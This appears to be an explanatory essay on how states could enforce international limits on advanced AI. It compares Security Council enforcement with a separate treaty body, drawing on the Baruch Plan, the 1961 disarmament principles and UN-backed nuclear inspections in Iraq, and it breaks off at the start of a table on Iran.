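# Enforcing international limits on advanced AI: the UN Security Council or a separate body

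## What enforcement requires and what the Security Council can do

An international limit on advanced AI would be an agreement among states to restrict how they build or use the most capable AI systems. No treaty sets such a limit. The idea comes from arms control, and it has gained support as AI developers have begun to warn about their own products. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, told the UN Security Council that badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. Some proposals cover superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Others are narrower and cover specific uses, such as designing biological weapons.

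Any such agreement must settle what happens when a party breaks it. In nuclear arms control, violations have usually been referred to the Security Council, the fifteen-member UN body with the legal power to order sanctions or authorise force. But each of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the UK and the US) can block its decisions, and the US and China lead the world in AI. This has led to interest in a separate body, which states would create by its own treaty, with its own members and voting rules.

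A promise alone might not hold. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a simple game to reconstruct the thinking of people who want their country to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Two countries each choose whether to race. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The numbers only rank the outcomes. Both countries prefer joint restraint to a joint race, yet each does better by racing whatever the other does. In this game, an agreement survives only if breaking it brings a response that makes racing alone worse than restraint, and governments expect that response.

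Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the view that states gain by racing. They argue that racing raises the risk of catastrophe so much that even the likely winner is worse off. A government that believed them would need less policing. President Trump's remark to the UN General Assembly in September 2026, that the US leads China "by a lot" and will keep it that way, suggests that the racing view still influences policy.

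### What an AI agreement could restrict

Developers train a modern AI model by using computers to repeatedly adjust billions of numerical settings so that the model performs better on a huge body of examples. One arithmetic operation in this process is a FLOP, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. Larger runs have generally produced more capable models, though better methods also let developers reach the same capability with less computing.

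A training run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips for 100 days, and the chips alone would draw some 20 megawatts. This rough estimate assumes that the run achieves 40% of the H100's peak speed, which is up to about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. Analysts also measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100.

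An agreement might cap the size of training runs, limit how many chips a state may hold outside inspection, or forbid some kinds of research, such as work on methods that train models with far less computing power. Research is the hardest of these to police, because a few people can do much of it with little equipment and the results spread easily. A finished model is also hard to contain, because it is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects and few firms can make the advanced ones. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest features. Tens of thousands of chips also need a building with heavy power lines and cooling. Proposals therefore usually focus on controlling chips and data centres, much as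 nuclear inspectors keep account of uranium and plutonium. The comparison is imperfect because the amount of plutonium in a bomb changes little from year to year, whereas a cap fixed in FLOP will allow more capable models as training methods improve.

### Four steps, and who holds them

Enforcement is what states or institutions do after a violation to stop, reverse or penalise it. First, someone has to detect the violation, and an authorised body has to make a non-compliance finding, a formal decision that the state has broken its obligations. Then someone has to decide on a response, and someone has to carry it out.

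Different bodies can carry out different steps of enforcement. Suppose forty states agree to cap the size of training runs, and one of them exceeds the cap in a data centre it never declared. A neighbour's satellite detects heat from the cooling plant. The treaty's inspectors visit, and the treaty's council votes that the state has broken the cap. The Security Council then orders a halt to chip sales to that state, and customs officers in the exporting countries stop the shipments. If the inspectors cannot get in, the treaty's council cannot reach a majority, a permanent member vetoes the Security Council's order, or an exporting country knowingly lets shipments through, the violator keeps its model.

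*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five international security agreements with AI in mind. In its account of the nuclear system, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects, and its 35-member Board of Governors can refer non-compliance to the Security Council. The Agency cannot punish anyone, but the Council can impose sanctions, which each member state must then apply through national measures.

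### The Council's legal powers

The Council's authority comes from the United Nations Charter, the organisation's 1945 founding treaty, and Chapter VII sets out the Council's coercive powers. Under Article 39, the Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then recommend measures or decide on them. Article 41 covers measures short of force, including a complete or partial break in economic relations and communications, and is broad enough to cover a ban on selling chips or renting out computing power. If the Council considers such measures inadequate, Article 42 allows it to take military action by air, sea or land, including a blockade.

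Article 39 does not mention treaty violations. The Council could therefore treat a training run as a threat to the peace even if no AI treaty existed or the state concerned had never joined one. Conversely, even if a treaty body proved a violation beyond doubt, the Council could still decide that peace was not under threat, or make no decision.

Two further Charter articles give the Council's decisions a reach that no separate body could match. Under Article 25, all UN members agree to accept and carry out those decisions, so a decision binds even states that voted against it or had no vote. Under Article 103, a member's Charter obligations prevail over its obligations under any other international agreement. A state could not cite a trade treaty to justify continuing to ship chips to a country under Council sanctions, nor could an AI treaty release its parties from a Council decision.

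The Council has no troops. The drafters of the Charter expected members to place forces at its disposal through special agreements under Article 43, but Johnson (2014), a former deputy legal counsel of the UN, points out in *Uniting for Peace* that no state has ever concluded one. Instead, Johnson writes, the Council has since the early 1990s authorised willing states or organisations to use "all necessary means", a phrase that covers armed force. Sanctions also depend on national governments. States therefore carry out the last of the four steps even when the Council works as its founders hoped.

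### Nine votes and the veto

Under Article 27, procedural decisions need nine votes out of fifteen. All other decisions need nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", which gives each permanent member a veto. In March 2014 Russia used its veto to defeat a draft resolution on Ukraine that thirteen members supported, with one abstaining. In practice an abstention does not count as a veto. The United Nations' *Voting System* page explains that a permanent member that has doubts but does not want to block a text can abstain, and the text passes if nine others support it. Any seven members, permanent or not, can also defeat a proposal by withholding their votes.

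Article 27(3) contains a limited rule against judging one's own case. A party to a dispute must abstain from voting on decisions under Chapter VI, which deals with peaceful settlement, and under one paragraph on regional arrangements. The rule does not cover Chapter VII, so a permanent member suspected of breaking an AI agreement could vote on whether its own conduct threatened the peace and on sanctions against itself.

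The ways around the veto also depend on the five permanent members. Amending the Charter requires ratification by two thirds of UN members, including all five (Article 108). If a state won a judgment at the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, and the loser ignored it, the winner could ask the Security Council for help (Article 94), but a permanent member could veto any action.

### What the General Assembly can do

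Every UN member has one vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. In 1950 the Assembly set out a procedure for use when the Council is blocked. North Korea had invaded the South that June, and the Council was able to recommend military help only because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. When the Soviet delegates returned and began to veto, the US proposed the procedure, and the General Assembly adopted it as *Uniting for peace* (1950) by 52 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions.

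The procedure applies when disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting and there appears to be a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Assembly takes up the matter at once, if necessary in an emergency special session within 24 hours, and may recommend collective measures. These may include armed force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and a forbidden training run with no attack behind it would be hard to class as more than a threat.

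The Assembly can only recommend measures on peace and security, and states may ignore its recommendations. No Charter provision binds states to them as Article 25 binds states to the Council's decisions. Article 11(2) also requires the Assembly to refer any question "on which action is necessary" to the Council. In a 1962 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice read "action" there as coercive or enforcement action, which only the Council can order. The *Assembly for Peace Handbook* (2024), which the UN University's policy research centre (UNU-CPR) wrote at the Assembly's request, adds that Uniting for Peace created no new powers, only a faster way to use those the Assembly already had. Recommendations on peace and security also need a two-thirds majority.

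General Assembly resolutions can still matter. UNU-CPR's *Reference table* records that in 1956 the Assembly called for foreign forces to leave Egypt, after Britain, France and Israel attacked it, and authorised the first UN peacekeeping force. The same year, it called on the Soviet Union to withdraw its troops from Hungary. Britain and France pulled out under heavy financial pressure from the US, but the Soviet troops stayed. The Assembly had much the same authority in both cases, and the outcomes differed because of what other powerful states were willing to do. Johnson also gives examples of what he calls "voluntary sanctions", such as the Assembly's 1986 request that states tighten an oil embargo on South Africa. An Assembly majority could similarly ask chip exporters to cut off a violator, though the exporters would decide for themselves whether to comply.

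The Assembly can also set up its own bodies, as it did with the Independent International Scientific Panel, whose co-chair, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, addressed the Council in September 2026. Such a panel can assess risks and may help with detection, but the Assembly cannot give it the power to compel, because the Assembly lacks that power itself.

### The two leading AI powers

The US and China are the states most able to break a limit on advanced AI, and they are also two of the states best protected from the Council. The Council could act against either one only if that government voted for the measure or abstained. Either government could also block action against an ally. The Council could still use its powers against most other countries if no permanent member vetoed the resolution.

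A separate body could make findings without giving anyone a veto over them. But it would have no force of its own to use against either country, and its members could lawfully supply little, since the Charter bars them from using force except in self-defence or with the Council's authority (Articles 2(4), 51 and 53). Its members could refuse to trade with the violator, at a cost to themselves, and withhold any benefits the treaty offered. A state that never joined would have no obligations to the body.

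The United States and China disagreed at the September 2026 Council meeting. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulatory body and wanted cooperation to focus on sharing best practices, while China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks and emergency response mechanisms. As reported, neither government agreed to a body that could rule against it. Amodei asked the Council for common testing standards, better verification, a system for reporting serious incidents and a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. These requests cover rules and detection but not who would decide on a response.

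### Three positions

The main argument for relying on the Council is that it already has the power to bind every UN member, and a new treaty is unlikely to achieve as much. A technical agency could inspect data centres and refer violations to the Council, as the IAEA does with nuclear cases. The veto would do little harm in dealing with third countries if the US and China both wanted a limit. If they did not, a different voting rule would hardly change their minds. The obvious objection is that the plan fails in the cases that matter most. The Council may also be too slow. According to a commentary from the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, the Council's permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945 and many UN procedures date from the era of telegrams.

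Supporters of a separate body, including those behind a September 2026 call for an AI institution, can answer that a state able to veto the response to a violation need not also be able to block a finding that one occurred. The body's own treaty could let it make findings by majority vote and commit its members in advance to fixed penalties, so that nobody would have to assemble a coalition during a crisis. The body might still refer the gravest cases to the Council, so the choice is partly about which steps to move out of the Council. Sceptics doubt that the US or China would join a body that could rule against them, or obey it if they did.

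The remaining position leaves enforcement to states, which would watch one another and respond with their own trade measures, alliances and threats. Governments already use some of these tools without a treaty. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* describes how the US restricts China's access to high-end chips while licensing some sales, such as Nvidia's H200. States can act quickly and without a Security Council vote, but each government then judges its rival's conduct itself, on evidence that other countries may be unable to check. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some promise in carefully designed deterrence, but they count preventive war among the dangers of an AI race because a government that expects AGI to give its rival lasting dominance has a reason to attack first.

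## The Baruch Plan and the 1961 disarmament principles

In 1946 the US, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed the first scheme to exempt enforcement of an arms agreement from the veto. That January the General Assembly had created a UN Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses. Its twelve members were the eleven states then on the Security Council, plus Canada. The State Department asked five consultants to prepare the American position. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, chaired the group, which included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. They wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report because Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led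 the committee that supervised it.

### Ownership instead of inspection

The consultants concluded unanimously that the idea they started from, a promise by states not to build bombs, checked by international inspectors, would not work. Making fuel for a power station and making material for a bomb involve mostly the same steps, so inspectors would have to judge what a plant's owners meant to do with its output. The consultants cited an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments and know the process as thoroughly as its operators. Suspicion would also persist, and a state that feared its rival was cheating would have a reason to start its own secret programme.

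Barnard and colleagues therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international agency that would do the dangerous work itself. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that made bomb material and be the only body allowed to research atomic explosives. States and companies could still run small research reactors and, under licence, some kinds of power plant. Reserving the dangerous work for the Authority would make violations much easier to recognise. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other uranium mine is a violation, and inspectors need not establish what the uranium is for.

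A country could still seize the Authority's plants on its own territory. The consultants did not expect the Authority to defend the plants, since any UN guard would be little more than symbolic. They proposed spreading plants and stockpiles around the world, so that a seizure would warn everyone and leave other countries with similar plants on their own soil. They also proposed keeping stockpiles small and, where possible, mixing the nuclear material with substances that made it useless for bombs until they were removed. They estimated that a country diverting such material from a power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons.

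The consultants proposed no punishments. They wanted the warning to come early enough for other states to act, alone or together, and left open what those states would do. They thought the Security Council might oversee the Authority in much the way that congressional committees oversee an American agency. No veto could suppress the warning, and other states could take over the plants within their borders without a vote. Doing so would start an arms race without stopping the violator, but the plan protected states by ensuring that none began the race far ahead.

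### Baruch's penalties

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present the American proposal. In his speech to the Commission on 14 June, now known as *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch (1946) kept the Authority and added penalties. The treaty would fix punishments in advance for five offences: illegally possessing or using a bomb, illegally possessing or separating bomb material, seizing the Authority's property, wilfully interfering with its work, and running dangerous projects without its licence. Baruch wanted the penalties to be as immediate and certain as possible, and he insisted that the veto must not protect violators from them. He did not ask states to give up the veto on other matters.

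He argued that another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch, but perhaps only 12 months if it seized a working plant, or less if it had also prepared in secret. He thought this left too little time for a long discussion of how to respond. A year is long enough for the Council to meet and vote many times, so the obstacle to acting against a violator with a permanent seat was its veto rather than the delay.

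Baruch did not explain who would carry out the punishment, and his Authority had no army. In the version that the Commission adopted in December, the Authority would report serious violations to the treaty's parties, the General Assembly and the Security Council. The Commission also noted that a grave violation might justify self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter. In practice only the US could have punished the Soviet Union. Acheson wrote in his memoirs that Moscow could only see the clause as an attempt to turn the UN into an alliance behind an American threat of war. The clause was also legally weak, because the Charter prevails over other treaties. A permanent member that promised not to use its veto in atomic cases could probably still have used it to block the Council.

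### Gromyko's counterproposal and the vote

Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention to ban the production and use of atomic weapons. States would destroy their stocks within three months of the convention taking effect, and each government would punish violators under its own laws. The draft did not provide for international ownership or inspectors.

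The two governments also wanted to take the main steps in opposite orders. Baruch said the US would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system was working and punishments were in place. The Soviet Union would therefore have opened its territory to foreign surveyors and given up its own bomb project while the US still had a stockpile. A parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand records the Soviet complaint that the American plan "postponed everything essential". The Soviet Union wanted the ban first, which would have meant the US destroying its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some.

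Gromyko flatly rejected the plan on 24 July, partly because of its voting rule. Majority voting reassures only states that expect to find allies. Under the plan, decisions would have passed by majority vote outside the Security Council, and the US could count on the majority (Nuremberg Media, *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations*, 2021).

The Soviet position then moved a little. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, describes documents from Stalin's personal files. In October 1946 a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation warned that it appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed permanent international control with special inspection bodies, within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved. Molotov told the General Assembly in December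 that the veto would not apply to the inspectors' daily work. Detailed Soviet proposals of June 1947 called for a control commission that would recommend measures against violators to the Security Council, which would decide. By then both governments accepted, at least on paper, that no state should be able to veto an inspection. They still disagreed about who should own the plants, which steps came first and who could punish violators.

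At the end of December 1946 the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could use its veto to block the plan to suspend the veto. The Council never adopted the plan.

### Why the plan failed

Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates were privately calling the veto clause "unrealistic" soon after Baruch's speech. OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, gives the Soviet Union's refusal to surrender its veto as one reason for the abstention. It adds that the Soviet Union's stated objection was that the plan did not prohibit the bomb.

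The Soviet Union was not ready to accept the rest of the plan either, which suggests that the veto clause was not decisive. Its 1947 proposals left mines and plants in national hands, whereas international ownership had been the core of the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which had no penalties for anyone to veto. A draft directive of November 1948, described by the Wilson Center, instructed Soviet delegates to treat even a quota on atomic production as useless without a ban on the weapons. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either.

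American policy also suggests that an agreement was unlikely even without Baruch's clause, though the clause made it easier for the Soviet Union to justify refusing. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman refused any agreement to eliminate American bombs without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build its own. The US was demobilising its army and, according to OSTI, saw the bomb as its counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reviews the years from 1944 to 1951 and finds that radical schemes for control can win broad support that is nonetheless "tenuous and cynical". Gromyko's recollection is a participant's account given years later, but the date of Stalin's programme supports it.

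The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The UN dissolved the Commission in 1952. The IAEA, founded in 1957, is a much weaker body that inspects national plants without owning them.

### The McCloy-Zorin principles

By 1961 both countries had hydrogen bombs, and their stated aim had widened to "general and complete disarmament", under which states would keep only the forces they needed for internal order. The American negotiator was John McCloy, who had sat on Acheson's committee in 1946, and the Soviet negotiator was Valerian Zorin, a deputy foreign minister. The two sides met in Washington, Moscow and New York between June and September (United Nations, 1961). During those months East Germany began building the Berlin Wall and the Soviet Union resumed nuclear tests. The two governments still published a joint statement of principles on 20 September.

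McCloy and Zorin agreed that states should create an International Disarmament Organization within the UN framework, with every party as a member. Its inspectors would have unrestricted access "without veto" to every place they needed to see. States would disarm in stages, starting each one only after they had verified the last, and no state was to gain a military advantage at any stage. States would also supply troops for a UN peace force strong enough to deter or suppress any use of arms in breach of the UN's principles.

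The statement was far less ambitious than the Baruch Plan in that it provided for neither international ownership nor fixed penalties. The negotiators removed the veto from inspection but did not settle who would decide on the response to a violation. They said the peace force should operate in accordance with the Charter, without agreeing who would command it or order it to act. The Soviet draft treaty of March 1962 placed the force at the disposal of the Security Council, which made its use subject to the veto.

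The US and the Soviet Union also failed to agree on what inspectors could inspect. The US wanted a sentence saying that verification should cover the weapons and forces that states kept, to make sure they did not exceed agreed levels. McCloy dropped the sentence to save the statement but restated it in a letter to Zorin on 20 September. Zorin replied the same day that the Soviet Union supported control over disarmament but firmly opposed control over armaments, which he regarded as a cover for spying. The US State Department's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations to the Department of State* cites both letters.

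Suppose a state says it has 1,000 missiles and agrees to destroy 300. The Soviet Union wanted inspectors to watch the 300 being destroyed, while the United States wanted them also to check that 700 remained, and not 900. Without that second check, the destruction proves little, because the state might have understated its arsenal or built more missiles. But inspectors who count the remaining missiles learn where they are, which would help an enemy plan a first strike. The Soviet Union had particular reason to worry about this in 1961, because it had far fewer long-range missiles than many Americans believed. A limit on AI chips raises the same verification problem, because inspectors who watch a state surrender 10,000 chips learn nothing about those in a data centre it never declared.

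The US secretary of state, Dean Rusk, said just before the text was published that it was "not a disarmament agreement or plan". The two governments had not agreed on how to resume general talks or who should take part, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Agreement On Aim Of Arms Talks*. The General Assembly welcomed the principles in December, and a committee of eighteen nations began discussing disarmament in Geneva the following March. There the US offered a compromise on inspecting the arms that states kept. Each state would divide its territory into zones and declare what each contained, and inspectors would open more zones as disarmament advanced, so that they would not learn where everything was at once. The committee never produced a treaty on general disarmament.

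### Clark and Sohn's revised UN

The idea of inspecting by zones came from Louis Sohn, a Harvard law professor. He and the lawyer Grenville Clark had already proposed in detail who should command an international force. *World Peace Through World Law* (1958), their book, rewrote the UN Charter article by article. Under its plan, a General Assembly with votes weighted by population would take final responsibility for disarmament and peace. The Assembly would elect an Executive Council to replace the Security Council, and no state would have a veto. States would disband their armed forces in stages over about a decade, under UN inspection. The UN would keep a standing force of several hundred thousand volunteers, recruited from many countries so that no single government could dominate it.

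This plan gives all four steps of enforcement to one organisation, including the last, which every other design leaves to states. But its force of a few hundred thousand soldiers could not have coerced the US or the Soviet Union of 1958, so it would work only after both had disarmed, and neither was likely to disarm until it trusted the force. Under Article 108, all five permanent members would also have had to ratify a revised Charter that abolished their veto. Clark and Sohn tried to keep the UN from becoming too powerful by restricting it to matters directly concerned with preventing war, but a state that had disarmed would have had little recourse if those restrictions failed.

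### An international monopoly on advanced AI

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) revives the Acheson-Lilienthal idea. It considers four ways in which states might govern AI with military uses. A small club of powers could keep the technology from everyone else, as the nuclear powers have tried to do. States could accept verified limits on development. They could hand the most advanced work to a single international body, which the paper calls an International Monopoly. Or they could end up dominated by whoever pulls ahead.

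Emery-Xu and colleagues' main argument for a monopoly follows the reasoning of 1946. Inspectors could concentrate on where the chips are, because nobody else may have that much computing power, whereas under a cap states keep large data centres and inspectors must find out what runs on them. The body would control the supply of advanced chips as the Atomic Development Authority would have controlled uranium. AI may also favour whoever leads, because each advance can speed up the next. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that if major powers such as the US and the EU pooled their resources, they might get so far ahead that rivals would not try to catch up, and the body would have less need to punish anyone.

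That would be useful because the first state to develop a transformative AI system might become too powerful for anyone to punish afterwards. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest two precautions. The body could keep its computers where any major power could destroy them with a conventional strike. Alternatively, it could require digital keys from several powers before a training run started. Each of those powers would then have a veto, but unlike in the Security Council, a deadlock would stop the dangerous activity instead of protecting it. The keys would work only on computers inside the system.

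The 1946 safeguard of spreading plants around the world would help less with AI. Baruch estimated that a country that seized a nuclear plant would still need up to a year to make a bomb, whereas a country that seized a data centre holding a finished model could copy the file and start using it almost at once. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that a state or group of states might take control of the body and shut others out, and that poorer countries would hesitate to trust it. They also say that a monopoly on large data centres could become less effective as training methods improve. They judge the non-proliferation club the most feasible option, but say it is too soon to know which would work best. The club's members would have the lightest obligations, however, and would include both the US and China.

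They are sceptical about verified limits because they find no clear case of major powers restricting development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The superpowers joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons when they already had nuclear ones. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned the deployment of weapons that neither side thought very useful, and the US left a treaty limiting missile defences once those defences began to look workable. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, answers that the nuclear arms talks of the 1970s show that bitter rivals can cooperate on matters of survival. But those talks capped arsenals that both sides kept. No major power has ever handed such a weapon to an international body, which also counts against a monopoly.

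A better reply is that a government gives up little by renouncing a weapon it could not control, whether or not it has a substitute. Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves observe that biological weapons were of limited use partly because they could harm the side that used them. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence make a similar argument, because they expect its makers to lose control of it. If governments accepted Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument that even the likely winner of an AI race ends up worse off, the historical claim would no longer apply to superintelligence. A ban would still need enforcement. The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme for years after signing it.

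## Iraq and Iran: nuclear inspection backed by the Security Council

Nuclear safeguards have inspectors, which the 1972 ban on biological weapons lacked, and a formal process for referring the inspectors' findings to the Security Council. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, five states may keep their nuclear weapons. Every other party promises not to acquire any and accepts IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. The five are also the Council's permanent members, so the Council has never had to respond to a safeguards violation by a state that could veto the response.

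### From a declaration to the Security Council

A state begins by declaring its nuclear material and the layout of the plants that handle it. Plant operators then keep accounts, much as a warehouse keeps track of its stock, and inspectors visit to compare the accounts with what they can count, weigh and sample. They calculate how much is missing:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

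A plant that starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships out 150 kg should hold 550 kg. If inspectors find 547 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for. Small gaps are normal because instruments are imprecise and material sticks to pipes, so inspectors check whether such causes could explain the gap. They also compare it with a "significant quantity", roughly what a state would need for one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235. Enrichment raises the share to between 3% and 5% for most power stations and to about 90% for weapons. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, and it uses seals and cameras to monitor material between visits.

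This method depends on what the state declares, because a secret plant that uses secret uranium never appears in the accounts. The IAEA can ask for a special inspection of an undeclared site, but it has rarely done so and cannot force its way in. In 1997 its Board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplementary agreement. States that join must declare their uranium mines, the factories that make centrifuge parts and some research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site where they are already working. They can also wipe surfaces for uranium particles, which may show years later how far the uranium had been enriched.

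Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, inspectors report violations to the Director General, the Agency's head, who must pass the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to correct the violation and reports it to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not comply within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off technical help and ask for the return of supplied equipment, and the Agency can suspend the state's membership rights. Only the Council or individual governments can impose harsher measures. The Board can find a state non-compliant by a simple majority, and no member has a veto.

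Neither the Statute nor the standard safeguards agreement defines "non-compliance". The Board decides case by case, and its decisions have not followed an obvious rule. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77%. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find the country in non-compliance. That same year it found Libya in non-compliance but reported the case to the Council for information only, because Libya had admitted to its weapons programme and was dismantling it. This discretion lets the Board treat a laboratory experiment differently from a weapons programme, but it also lets an accused state argue that it is being punished because other states are hostile to it, rather than for what it did.

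An AI treaty could leave less to judgement by defining a violation as, for example, any undeclared training run above a fixed number of FLOP. It could also borrow a rule from the nuclear agreements that lets the IAEA's Board report a state when the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone to weapons, even if nobody has shown that any has. Under this rule, a state cannot escape referral simply by keeping inspectors away from the evidence.

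### Iraq and the special inspectors

Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969. By the 1980s, IAEA inspectors were visiting its main nuclear centre, at Tuwaitha near Baghdad, about twice a year, and they found all the declared material in place. In August 1990 Iraq invaded Kuwait, and early the next year a US-led coalition drove it out with the Council's authority. Inspectors who entered Iraq after the war found a secret nuclear programme that had employed thousands of people and tried several methods of enrichment. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had not visited. After invading Kuwait, Iraq had also begun a rushed project to make a single bomb from its declared reactor fuel, which it hoped to finish between inspections.

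The Council set the terms of the ceasefire in Resolution 687 of 3 April 1991. Iraq had to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 km and any material it could use in nuclear weapons. The Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to deal with the missiles and the chemical and biological weapons, and gave the nuclear work to the IAEA, which UNSCOM would assist. The Council also kept the trade embargo it had imposed after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and Iraq could not sell oil freely until the Council agreed that it had disarmed.

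UNSCOM could do far more than ordinary IAEA inspectors. Its teams could go anywhere in Iraq without notice, copy or remove documents, interview officials, take samples and install cameras. They flew their own helicopters over suspected sites, and the US lent them a U-2 spy plane. They also supervised the destruction of what they found, a task most inspection systems leave to states.

Iraq obstructed the inspectors from the start. In June 1991 Iraqi guards fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment. That September Iraqi forces held 44 inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors would not hand back documents about the weapons programme. Both times the Council backed its inspectors, and Iraq gave way. Few violators of an AI agreement would be as easy to pressure as Iraq was. It had just lost a war, American aircraft were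 patrolling parts of its territory, and no permanent member was then willing to protect it.

By the end of 1998 UNSCOM had overseen the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, about 38,500 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agents and more than 3,000 tonnes of their ingredients. The IAEA had removed all of Iraq's known weapons-usable nuclear material by early 1994. Biological weapons took longer to uncover. The inspectors needed four years, even with almost unlimited access. UNSCOM noticed that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents. It admitted putting them into weapons only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected that August.

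The permanent members' agreement broke down before the inspections ended. The embargo had no end date, so lifting it required a new Council decision, which the US or the UK could veto. This prevented states friendly to Iraq from ending the sanctions, but it also weakened Iraq's reason to comply. In 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said the US did not agree that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. Russia, France and China increasingly wanted them eased. In October 1997 all three abstained when the Council threatened Iraqi officials with a travel ban, and Iraq ordered the American inspectors out within days. A compromise on access to Saddam's palaces held for a few months. Iraq stopped all cooperation on 31 October 1998, then partly resumed it under threat of attack. In December UNSCOM's chairman reported that Iraq was still obstructing his teams.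 The inspectors left, and the US and the UK bombed Iraq for four days without a new Council vote.

UNSCOM never returned to Iraq. It had relied on governments for experts and intelligence, and in early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used its monitoring work to listen to Iraqi military communications. The reports gave Iraq evidence for its long-standing claim that the inspectors were spies. In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), whose inspectors were employed by the UN rather than lent by governments. France, Russia and China abstained from the vote, and Iraq kept UNMOVIC out for almost three years.

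In November 2002, with American troops gathering in the Gulf, the Council voted unanimously for Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in less than four months. It found no stockpiles of banned weapons, but it ruled that one type of missile exceeded the permitted range and supervised the destruction of about 70 of them. The IAEA reported no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The US and the UK wanted the Council to declare that Iraq had failed to take its final opportunity, while France, Russia and Germany wanted more time for inspections. France threatened a veto, and the draft resolution was not certain to get the nine votes it needed. Its sponsors dropped it on 17 March 2003, and the invasion began three days later.

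The inspectors had been closer to the truth than the governments that overrode them. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, which the US had set up to look for the weapons, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme. UNMOVIC could report evidence, but only the Council could decide whether Iraq was in breach. When the permanent members disagreed, two of them acted on their own reading of the evidence. A separate body with the power to make a formal finding would have made the invasion harder to justify, but could not have stopped it.

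### Iran from 2005 to 2026

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building a large enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran had not yet declared the plant to the IAEA, and inspectors later found that it had concealed nuclear work for 18 years. France, Germany and the UK delayed a referral to the Security Council while they negotiated a pause in enrichment, but the talks broke down in 2005.

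| Date | Who acted | What happened | Votes for–against, abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | IAEA Board | Found Iran in non-compliance | 22–1, 12 |
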